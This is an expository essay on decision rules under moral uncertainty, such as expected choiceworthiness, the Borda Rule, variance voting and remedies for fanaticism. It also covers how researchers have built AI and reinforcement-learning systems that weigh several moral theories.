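The definition doesn't require a conscientious agent to mind a wrong fifty times as much if it is fifty times as grave. Her concern might grow only with the square root of how far an act falls short of the best one. If Susan were like this, she would still split the drug. Splitting falls short by one unit on one theory and two on the other, and the square roots add up to about 2.4. Treating either patient alone risks a shortfall of 50, whose square root is about 7.1. But in closer cases, such an agent would depart from MEC. Makins's proposal, which averages a person's own desires, departs further from MEC.

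Critics have more often questioned comparability. James Hudson argued that different theories must use incomparable units of value, which would make it impossible to hedge between them. MacAskill and Ord answer that some comparisons are obvious. For example, a theory could be exactly like utilitarianism except that Richard Nixon's welfare counts for nothing. Both theories give the same value to everyone else's welfare, so they have a common unit. Susan's two theories can be compared in the same way, because they differ only on whether Charlotte counts.

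Other comparisons are much harder. A theory of rights may forbid killing one person to save fifty while utilitarianism requires it, and there is no obvious way to tell which theory has more at stake. Sepielli once proposed comparing theories through rankings they share, but now accepts Toby Ord and Brian Hedden's objection that agreement about the relative size of two gaps in value does not determine the absolute size of either.

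An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows that a judgment shared by two theories can fail to give them a common unit of value. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. Suppose that a drug would give each of two people nine more years, and that the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If both people are 16, saving one is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism. If both are 64, saving one is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism. Using the value of saving one person as the common unit would therefore give an exchange rate of 9 to 1 in the first case and about 16.5 to 1 in the second.

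Finally, a rational agent might be averse to risk. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a cautious person values a gamble at its worse result plus a fraction of the possible improvement, and the fraction is smaller than the probability of the improvement. Suppose Susan squares the probability, so that an even chance counts as a quarter. Splitting is then worth 49 + 49p² and treating Charlotte alone is worth 100p², while treating Anne alone is still worth 50. If Susan is evenly divided, splitting remains best, at 61.25. But splitting is now best when her credence is between about 14 and 98 percent, rather than between about 2 and 96 percent as under MEC. At 10 percent credence, a cautious Susan should treat Anne alone, whereas under MEC she should split.

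MacAskill and Ord are open to a risk-weighted rule if it is also correct for factual uncertainty. But such a rule requires more comparability between theories than MEC does. MEC compares only differences in choiceworthiness, while a cautious agent has to know which result is worse, and so whether a total of 50 on one theory is as good as a total of 50 on the other.

### Optional self-sacrifice

Even when moral theories share a scale, MEC leaves people very little choice. In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers unless you put your legs in its path, which would destroy your legs. You are confident in common-sense morality, which makes the sacrifice admirable but optional, but you also have some credence in a demanding view on which refusing is seriously wrong.

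If common sense ranks the sacrifice above refusing, or ranks the two equally, MEC requires the sacrifice. If common sense ranks the sacrifice lower because of what you would lose, the answer depends on your credence in each view and how much better each view ranks one option than the other. Even then, one option will almost always be uniquely appropriate, since both are appropriate only if their expected choiceworthiness is exactly equal. Kaczmarek and Lloyd find this implausible for someone who is confident that the choice is hers to make.

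MacAskill and colleagues answer a related objection, that MEC would require people in rich countries to give away much of their money because Peter Singer might be right that they must. They reply that if Singer's view is too demanding, that is a reason to have less credence in it, and also holding it against MEC would count the same point twice. They also count a person's own interests toward an option's choiceworthiness. By their rough calculation, someone with at least 10 percent credence in Singer's view should give up $3,200, their estimate of the cost of saving a child's life, while someone with less than 1 percent credence may keep it.

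This makes MEC less demanding, but it doesn't make the sacrifice optional. As Kaczmarek and Lloyd point out, common sense holds that you may decide whether to sacrifice your legs to save five lives, not that your legs outweigh those lives. They therefore distinguish a reason's requiring strength, which counts toward an act being required, from its justifying strength, which counts toward the act being permissible. On their rule, an option is appropriate if its expected justifying strength is at least as great as the expected requiring strength of every alternative.

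Suppose you divide your credence evenly between a common-sense view and Singer's. Rescuing the five has a requiring strength and a justifying strength of 5 on both views. Refusing has a requiring strength of 0.5 on both, but its justifying strength is 10 on the common-sense view and 0.5 on Singer's, for an average of 5.25. Since this exceeds the requiring strength of rescuing, refusing is appropriate, and so is rescuing. With eight strangers on the track, the requiring strength of rescuing rises to 8, so you must rescue them.

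When the two strengths never differ, this rule gives the same results as MEC. It also has a fault similar to MEC's fanaticism problem, the influence of tiny credences in theories with enormous stakes. Kaczmarek and Lloyd acknowledge that a credence of 0.1 percent in a theory that provides a huge justification can make an option appropriate even though there are strong reasons against it on every theory.

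In a footnote, MacAskill and colleagues concede that what is rationally permissible may differ from what is most appropriate, and suggest that we would then need a separate theory of permissibility. Suppose that someone is certain of a theory on which two options are permissible, although there is more reason to choose one of them. If only appropriate options were rationally permissible, rationality would allow her only that one, even though she is certain that morality allows both. They call this result problematic.

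The concession fits their definition, on which an appropriate option is one that ranks at the top. Kaczmarek and Lloyd call any acceptable option appropriate, and can still say that rescuing is the better of two appropriate options. So the dispute is partly about what "appropriate" means, and partly about whether a theory that identifies only the top-ranked options is enough for someone deciding whether she may keep her legs.

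### Theories with no common scale

MEC needs numbers, and some theories provide only a ranking. On Kant's ethics, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. For people whose theories are all of this kind, they recommend the Borda Rule, which comes from the theory of voting. On each theory, an option earns one point for every option that ranks below it. We multiply the points by the person's credence in the theory and add up the results. (Ties call for a slightly more complicated count.)

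They illustrate the rule with Julia, a judge who is very confident that a murder defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she convicts him, the crowd will go home. If she orders a retrial, he will be acquitted later, when a riot is much less likely. Julia has credence in three theories.

| Julia's choice | Points on utilitarianism (35%) | Points on common-sense morality (34%) | Points on a deontological theory (31%) | Weighted score |
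|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Retrial | 1 | 2 | 1 | 134 |
| Acquit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 |

My Favorite Theory selects the conviction because it is best according to the most likely theory, and My Favorite Option selects it because it has the highest chance of being best. But the retrial is almost as likely to be best and is certain to be at least second best. The Borda Rule takes account of this and selects the retrial. A rule that chose the option that beats every other in pairwise comparisons would also select the retrial, but MacAskill and colleagues reject such rules because becoming more confident in a theory can change the result to one that is worse by that theory's own standards.

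Other theories measure how much better one option is than another, but they don't share a unit. MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting for these theories. We rescale the numbers each theory assigns to the options so that every theory has the same variance, a measure of spread, and then choose the option with the highest credence-weighted average. The aim is to give every theory "equal say", so that a theory has more influence only if the person has more credence in it.

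Sepielli objects that an earlier proposal of this kind, by Ted Lockhart, imposes comparisons from outside, and that nobody can treat a theory unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues agree that variance voting would be a poor way to discover how theories compare, but they offer it as a way to decide when there is no fact about how the theories compare. Rosenqvist would prefer to leave MEC unchanged and require people to revise theories that only rank options until those theories fit it. That would be simpler, but a person who thinks Kant may be right has credence in Kant's theory, not in a version revised to include numbers.

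### How a losing option can matter

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate an odd consequence of the Borda Rule with a manager, Jason, who is choosing among three job applicants. The first is a single mother with no other prospect of work, the second is a graduate from a privileged background who is the best qualified, and the third is a young Black man from a poor background who has other options for work. Jason has 30 percent credence in a view that ranks the mother first, then the graduate, then the young man; 30 percent in one that ranks the graduate first, then the young man, then the mother; and 40 percent in one that ranks the young man first, then the mother, then the graduate. The mother scores 100, the graduate 90 and the young man 110, so it is appropriate to hire the young man.

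Now suppose that the mother, who was not going to get the job, withdraws. Nothing has changed about the other two, but the graduate now wins by 60 to 40, because the views that prefer the graduate to the young man together have 60 percent of Jason's credence. Variance voting can produce similar reversals, but MEC cannot as long as each theory's numbers stay the same, because it scores every option separately.

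Such a reversal is consistent with the definition of appropriateness, but it is a strange preference for a rational agent to have. MacAskill and colleagues say they are unsure how serious the problem is. They could avoid it by scoring each option against every conceivable option, but then nobody could work out the scores. They also argue that the usual reasons for ruling out reversals are weak here. In elections, reversals encourage people to misreport their preferences, a problem that doesn't arise with moral theories.

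The other usual reason is that a person whose choices reverse in this way might trade in a circle and end up worse off. MacAskill and colleagues doubt this, citing work by Arif Ahmed on people with circular preferences. But two years earlier, MacAskill and Ord had used the same kind of argument, in the example of Ursula's trades, against My Favorite Option. If the argument is too weak to count against the Borda Rule, it is hard to see how it could count against My Favorite Option.

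### Dividing resources among theories

Lloyd presents a case in which MEC, My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option all seem to give the wrong answer. An investment banker plans to give most of her earnings to charity. She has 60 percent credence in a theory on which funding global health is by far the best option, and 40 percent in one on which funding work on climate change for the sake of future generations is by far the best. Suppose that on each theory, each percent of the money is worth 5 units if it goes to the favored cause and 1 unit if it goes to the other. If she gives h percent to global health and the rest to climate work, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when h is 100. MEC therefore implies that she should give everything to global health. Lloyd finds it more plausible that she should give 60 percent to global health and 40 percent to climate work.

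In Lloyd's property rights approach, we imagine that each theory has an owner who is certain it is true and holds a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. The owners may spend their shares or trade with one another, and the appropriate choice is the combined result. In the banker's case, the two owners have nothing to trade, so each funds a favorite charity and the money is split 60 to 40. If the banker were also choosing a career, the owner who cared about climate change might offer the other owner money in return for more of the banker's working hours, and use them for climate research.

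The shares depend only on credence, so nobody has to compare the stakes on different theories. This is convenient when no comparison is possible, but it seems a drawback when one theory clearly has much more at stake. Lloyd also considers the objection that dividing the money is merely a bias, like that of the many investors who spread their savings evenly over whatever funds a provider offers, which is not a rational response to risk. Lloyd replies that the intuition for dividing donations survives reflection much better, and denies that moral and factual uncertainty call for the same treatment.

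When a choice cannot be divided, each owner's chance of deciding it is proportional to credence. In Susan's case, each owner would have an even chance of controlling the vial. If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, that lottery is worth 25 and splitting the drug is worth 49. If it counts fully, the lottery is worth 75 and splitting is worth 98. Both owners would do better by agreeing to split, so Lloyd's approach appears to support the same choice as MEC for Susan, though not for the banker.

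## AI systems designed to choose the appropriate action

Someone who builds a machine to follow one moral theory may pick a false one. In 2017, Kyle Bogosian proposed instead giving the machine several theories, with a credence in each, and having it rank its options by appropriateness. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) describes his two reasons. The first is that engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about morality will find it hard to cooperate on a machine that obeys one theory. The second is that when opinion is divided among many theories, any one of them is unlikely to be correct.

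In Bogosian's framework, a decision situation consists of a decision-maker, a time, a set of options, a set of moral theories and a credence in each theory. The machine orders the options by appropriateness in four steps. It first merges the theories that share a scale, averaging them by credence as MEC does. It then gives Borda scores to the options under any theory that only ranks them. Next, it divides each set of scores by its standard deviation, so that no theory gains influence just because its numbers are large. Finally, it averages the results by credence and chooses the option with the highest score. MacAskill and colleagues similarly combine MEC, the Borda Rule and variance voting for people whose theories are of different kinds.

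### A small implementation

Takeshita and colleagues built a version of this system from three copies of the language model DeBERTa-v3. They trained each copy on short examples meant to reflect utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by moral rules) or virtue ethics. They weighted the three equally because a survey of philosophers had found similar support for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics.

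The deontological model produces a probability that an act is permissible. Takeshita and colleagues point out that this probability is not a measure of choiceworthiness. Suppose a model gives a 99 percent probability that a white lie is wrong and an 80 percent probability that a killing is wrong, because the killing may have been in self-defense. The lie is not necessarily worse. They therefore use only the ranking of these outputs, which removes some false precision but would still place the lie below the killing. They also consider a cutoff, which would count both acts as wrong but would produce many ties.

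On a test of everyday moral judgments, the separate models were correct between 71.5 and 77.1 percent of the time, and the combined system was correct 82.3 percent of the time. Combining imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy, so this is weak evidence that the system handles moral uncertainty well. Answers were also scored by whether they agreed with common sense, even though the project was supposed to be able to correct common sense. In a second test, with 16 pairs of acts, three doctoral students in philosophy agreed with the system on 14 pairs and with Delphi, a system trained on ordinary people's moral judgments, on 13. Neither test included moral dilemmas, where the theories are most likely to conflict.

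All three students thought that neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) make a similar complaint about machines whose only justification for an act is that it maximized a reward. Knoks and Slavkovik use "appropriate" in a different sense, to mean that a response is fitting. A donation to Doctors Without Borders is a fitting response if the donor gives because people are dying, but not if the donor gives to look good. Either donor may have chosen the appropriate option in MacAskill and colleagues' sense, so a machine that only ranks actions could meet that standard without giving fitting responses.

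### Learning agents and trolley problems

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early example by Abel and colleagues, "Cake or Death", in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. The agent can also ask a companion before acting. Suppose asking carries no penalty, the wrong action earns 0, and the agent considers both possibilities equally likely. Asking first then earns 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for killing without asking and 0.5 for baking without asking. The agent therefore asks, but this works only because the companion knows which action is ethical.

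Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, studied agents that must act while uncertain which moral theory is correct. For each theory, they defined a value function that measures the total choiceworthiness, under that theory, of an action and everything that follows. The function assumes that the agent's later actions will be compromises among all its theories.

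To show why this assumption matters, they simulated a runaway trolley that the agent could stop by pushing a large man in front of it, but only after lying to the man's guard. A standard training method assumes that each theory will control the next step. Agents trained this way often told the lie and then didn't push the man, a combination that neither theory recommends. Utilitarianism favored the lie as a means to the push, but deontology then outvoted it on the push itself.

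Their other simulations used the following values, where X is the number of people in the trolley's path.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Divert the trolley toward one person | −1 | −1 |
| Divert the trolley toward two people | −2 | −1 |
| Push a large man in front of it | −1 | −4 |
| Trigger a "doomsday" | −300 | −10 |

In the classic dilemma, the agent either does nothing or diverts the trolley toward one person. With five people in danger and equal credence in utilitarianism and deontology, MEC favors diverting it, because the two actions differ by four units under utilitarianism and by one under deontology. If the designer multiplies deontology's numbers by ten, MEC favors doing nothing, even though deontology still ranks the actions the same way. Ecoffet and Lehman think there may be no fact about which scale is correct, so they tried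 two voting methods that do not depend on it.

In Nash voting, a separate learning program votes for each theory. Every program has the same number of votes, which are weighted by the theory's credence. In the classic dilemma, each program used all its votes on its favorite action, so the theory with more credence won however many people were in danger. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row, with unknown stakes in the second, the programs sometimes saved votes and the result became somewhat sensitive to the stakes. Nash voting also failed to find compromises. Given a choice between doing nothing, diverting the trolley toward two people and pushing the man, the agent essentially never diverted the trolley, even though diverting it was the second-best option on both theories when more than two people were in danger.

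Variance voting did better in both dilemmas. Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the situations an agent might meet, so a theory's vote was stronger in situations where its stakes were higher. But the method failed when they added the doomsday button to the classic dilemma. Adding it often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, even though neither theory ever favored pressing the button.

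A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose five people are in danger and we apply variance voting to this choice alone. Without the button, diverting the trolley requires more than 50 percent credence in utilitarianism. Adding the button raises the standard deviation of utilitarianism's values to about 140, but that of deontology's to only about 4.5. Dividing by these standard deviations shrinks the utilitarian gain of four units to about 0.03 and the deontological loss of one unit to about 0.22, so diverting the trolley now requires about 89 percent credence in utilitarianism.

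The designer could remove the button from the calculation because no theory favors it. But a third theory that favored it would bring it back, even if that theory had very little credence. Nash voting doesn't have this problem. Ecoffet and Lehman do not say which method is best, but they reject picking a theory at random for each action. If a theory with 0.1 percent credence favored shutting down the internet forever, a machine that acted often enough would eventually do it.

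### Fanaticism

MEC has no random element, but an improbable theory can also determine its choice, a problem called fanaticism. Suppose a machine has 99 percent credence in a theory on which action A is worth 10 and action B is worth nothing, and 1 percent credence in a theory on which A is worth nothing and B is worth 1,001. The expected choiceworthiness of A is 9.9 and that of B is 10.01, so MEC selects B.

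Choosing B is not obviously a mistake. If the numbers were lives and the 1 percent were the chance of a disaster that only B would prevent, many people would choose B. But the stakes can grow without limit, so a theory with one-millionth of the machine's credence could determine everything the machine did.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define fanaticism formally in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. Roughly, a rule is fanatical at a given level of credence if, for any starting set of theories and options, we can add theories with no more than that much credence in total that determine the ranking of the options. They prove that MEC is fanatical at every level below one half, however small.

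They propose two remedies. One discards the highest and lowest evaluations of each option, up to a set share of credence, and averages the rest. In the example above, a 10 percent limit removes the improbable theory, so A ranks highest. The other ranks options by their credence-weighted median evaluation and is never fanatical under the definition they use.

Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that both remedies reduce sensitivity to stakes. Under the median rule, any theory with more than half the credence determines the choice by itself. If Susan were 51 percent confident that chimpanzee welfare counts fully, she would have to give Charlotte the whole vial, just as under My Favorite Theory. Discarding extremes reduces sensitivity less, but if the limit were 10 percent and Susan had 5 percent credence that chimpanzee welfare counts, she would have to let Charlotte die to gain one unit of welfare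 for Anne. Szabo and colleagues suggest that a moderate limit is probably the best compromise.

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a mildly harmful lie. He is 99 percent confident in utilitarianism but has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he considers only these two theories, MEC seems to forbid the lie. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die, which makes the expected choiceworthiness of both options negative infinity. In any real decision, each option has some chance of being infinitely wrong and some chance of being infinitely right, so the options all have undefined expected choiceworthiness and MEC can't be used to choose between them.

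They don't think Doug can escape by giving absolutism no credence, since he can imagine evidence for it. Their main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem, since there is some chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too, but admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one. This is a fair defense of MEC against rival treatments of moral uncertainty, but it is little help to an engineer who has to program a rule now.

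They also suggest treating absolutism as only a ranking, so that it gets Borda scores and cannot swamp other theories. Or Doug could assume that the two theories agree about how bad a lie is, but not about how good it is to save a life. Absolutism would then give saving lives only an infinitesimal value, and MEC would favor the lie. MacAskill and colleagues find this comparison less natural, but Doug needs to give it only one ninety-ninth as much credence as he gives absolutism.

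### Credences that depend on the option

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) proposes adjusting credences to the circumstances in which a machine acts. Its example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. FROBO can deal with only one of two fires. One is in a room containing scarce insulin, which could save many diabetics if the blockade lasts, and the other is in a room with an unconscious patient.

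FROBO has 60 percent credence in utilitarianism, which favors saving the insulin because FROBO predicts that the blockade will last. It has 40 percent credence in a deontological theory with a rule to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, which favors saving the patient. But FROBO has little time or computing power, and its prediction is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore give each theory's evaluation of each room a reliability factor of up to 1. The utilitarian evaluation of the left room gets 0.1, and the other three get 1.

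One of their methods caps each credence at the reliability factor and then rescales them to add up to 1. For the left room, the credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are capped at 0.1 and 0.4, then rescaled to 0.2 and 0.8. The credences for the right room stay the same.

| Theory | Weight for left room | Value of left room | Weight for right room | Value of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
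| Deontology | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 0.2 | | 1.2 |

FROBO therefore saves the patient, but it would have done so without any adjustment, since saving the patient scores 1.2 under the original credences and the insulin scores 0.6. The adjustment would change the decision if deontology valued saving the patient at 1 instead of 3. The insulin would then score higher under the original credences (0.6 to 0.4), and saving the patient would score higher under the adjusted ones (0.4 to 0.2).

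#### A violation of Dominance

The weights in the table differ between the two rooms because Szabo and Modgil's formal definition has a separate set of credences for every action. They show that this can make a machine choose an option that all its theories rank lower. In their second example, FROBO has 60 percent credence in act utilitarianism, under which the left room is worth 1 and the right 0. It has 40 percent credence in a two-level utilitarianism that follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences otherwise, under which the left room is worth 4 and the right 3. The left room is therefore worth one unit more under both theories.

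This time FROBO's computing power is so limited that every evaluation based on calculation gets a factor of 0.1. Only the two-level theory's evaluation of the right room gets a factor of 1, because it rests on a rule about saving lives. A second method multiplies each credence by its factor and rescales the results to sum to 1. The weights for the left room remain 0.6 and 0.4, because both theories are equally unreliable there. The weights for the right room become about 0.13 and 0.87. The left room scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room scores 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3, or about 2.61, so FROBO goes right.

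This violates Dominance. It could not happen if the weights were the same for both rooms, because the left room would then always score exactly one unit higher. The scores would be 2.2 and 1.2 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and about 3.61 and 2.61 with the other pair.

Szabo and Modgil recognize the violation and prove that it occurs in a wide class of methods like theirs. They discuss the weak Pareto principle, which covers the case where every theory ranks one option higher. They defend the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox. Women at the University of California, Berkeley, once had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the right room gets most of its weight from the theory that gives high scores to both rooms.

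The Berkeley comparison explains the arithmetic but does not justify the choice. Berkeley's overall rates accurately summarized what happened to two different groups of people. FROBO is one agent with one set of theories, and its confidence that a theory is true cannot depend on which room it is scoring. The left room is better whichever theory is true, so a conscientious agent who accepted these values would go left. The method's ranking is therefore not an appropriateness ordering as MacAskill and colleagues define it.

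The method also depends on where a theory's scale has its zero. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's values, the left room is worth 1 and the right 0. The left room is still better by one unit on that theory, but under the method it now wins by 1 to 0. MEC with fixed credences avoids this problem because its ranking depends only on differences in value.

Szabo and Modgil are right that an unreliable forecast should count for less, but we can allow for this by changing the values instead of the credences. Suppose there is an even chance that the blockade will end and make the insulin worthless. The value of the left room then falls from 1 to 0.5 on act utilitarianism and from 4 to 2 on the two-level theory. With the original credences, the right room scores 1.2 and the left room 1.1. Choosing the right room respects Dominance because the two-level theory now favors it too.

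### Language models and recent planners

Some recent systems handle moral uncertainty by prompting a language model. The prompt in *MET* (2026) lists several approaches and has the model use its own judgment to select one. The model can reason within the most defensible framework, compare several frameworks without a common measure, choose the most probable answer, maximize expected value, or choose the least harmful outcome. These approaches resemble the rival rules in the philosophical literature. The instruction to maximize expected value does not supply credences or a common scale.

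In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) first train a reinforcement learning agent on its task and then adjust its behavior using ethical feedback from a language model instead of human feedback.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses a formal ordering of moral theories, without numerical credences, in which the theories that the people concerned believe more take priority. In its running example, utilitarianism favors stealing insulin and an absolutist theory favors waiting. If one theory ranks higher, the planner follows it, and if they rank equally, a further procedure has to decide. A lower-ranked theory can therefore break ties but can never outweigh a higher one, however much is at stake according to the lower-ranked one. This prevents fanaticism, but it would also prevent Susan from splitting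 the drug if she found one of her theories even slightly more credible.

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues study how uncertain language models are when they face moral dilemmas. They find that making the models less confident brings their decisions closer to people's. This uncertainty is about which answer to give, and lowering a model's confidence in an answer does not give it a credence in any moral theory.

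### Whose credences count

Ecoffet and Lehman take an agent's credences from its designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. They also train agents on many sets of credences, so a designer who changes her mind can update an agent without retraining it. They leave it to future research whether an agent could revise its own credences from experience.

Szabo and colleagues mostly treat a credence as the share of a society that supports a theory. But if 99 percent of people are certain of one theory and 1 percent are certain of another, they disagree, but no one is uncertain. Letting the 1 percent decide seems undemocratic, which is largely why Szabo and colleagues find fanaticism unacceptable. They also apply their results to individuals, where the democratic argument doesn't apply. When one person has 1 percent credence that an act is monstrous, no minority is overruling a majority,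 and that person may have good reason to be cautious.

Szabo and Modgil also describe a system that relies on its user's credences. An AI assistant suggests holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote to its user, Sally, who leans toward Malaga because of its smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she has favored good-value hotels before, which is a reason to choose Lanzarote. Szabo and Modgil call this a deontological argument, though it is unclear what moral rule is involved. Sally replies that the hotel matters less this time because she will spend little time in it. The assistant records her answer for future trips, so its later advice depends on how she weighs the two considerations, even if its designer would weigh them differently.
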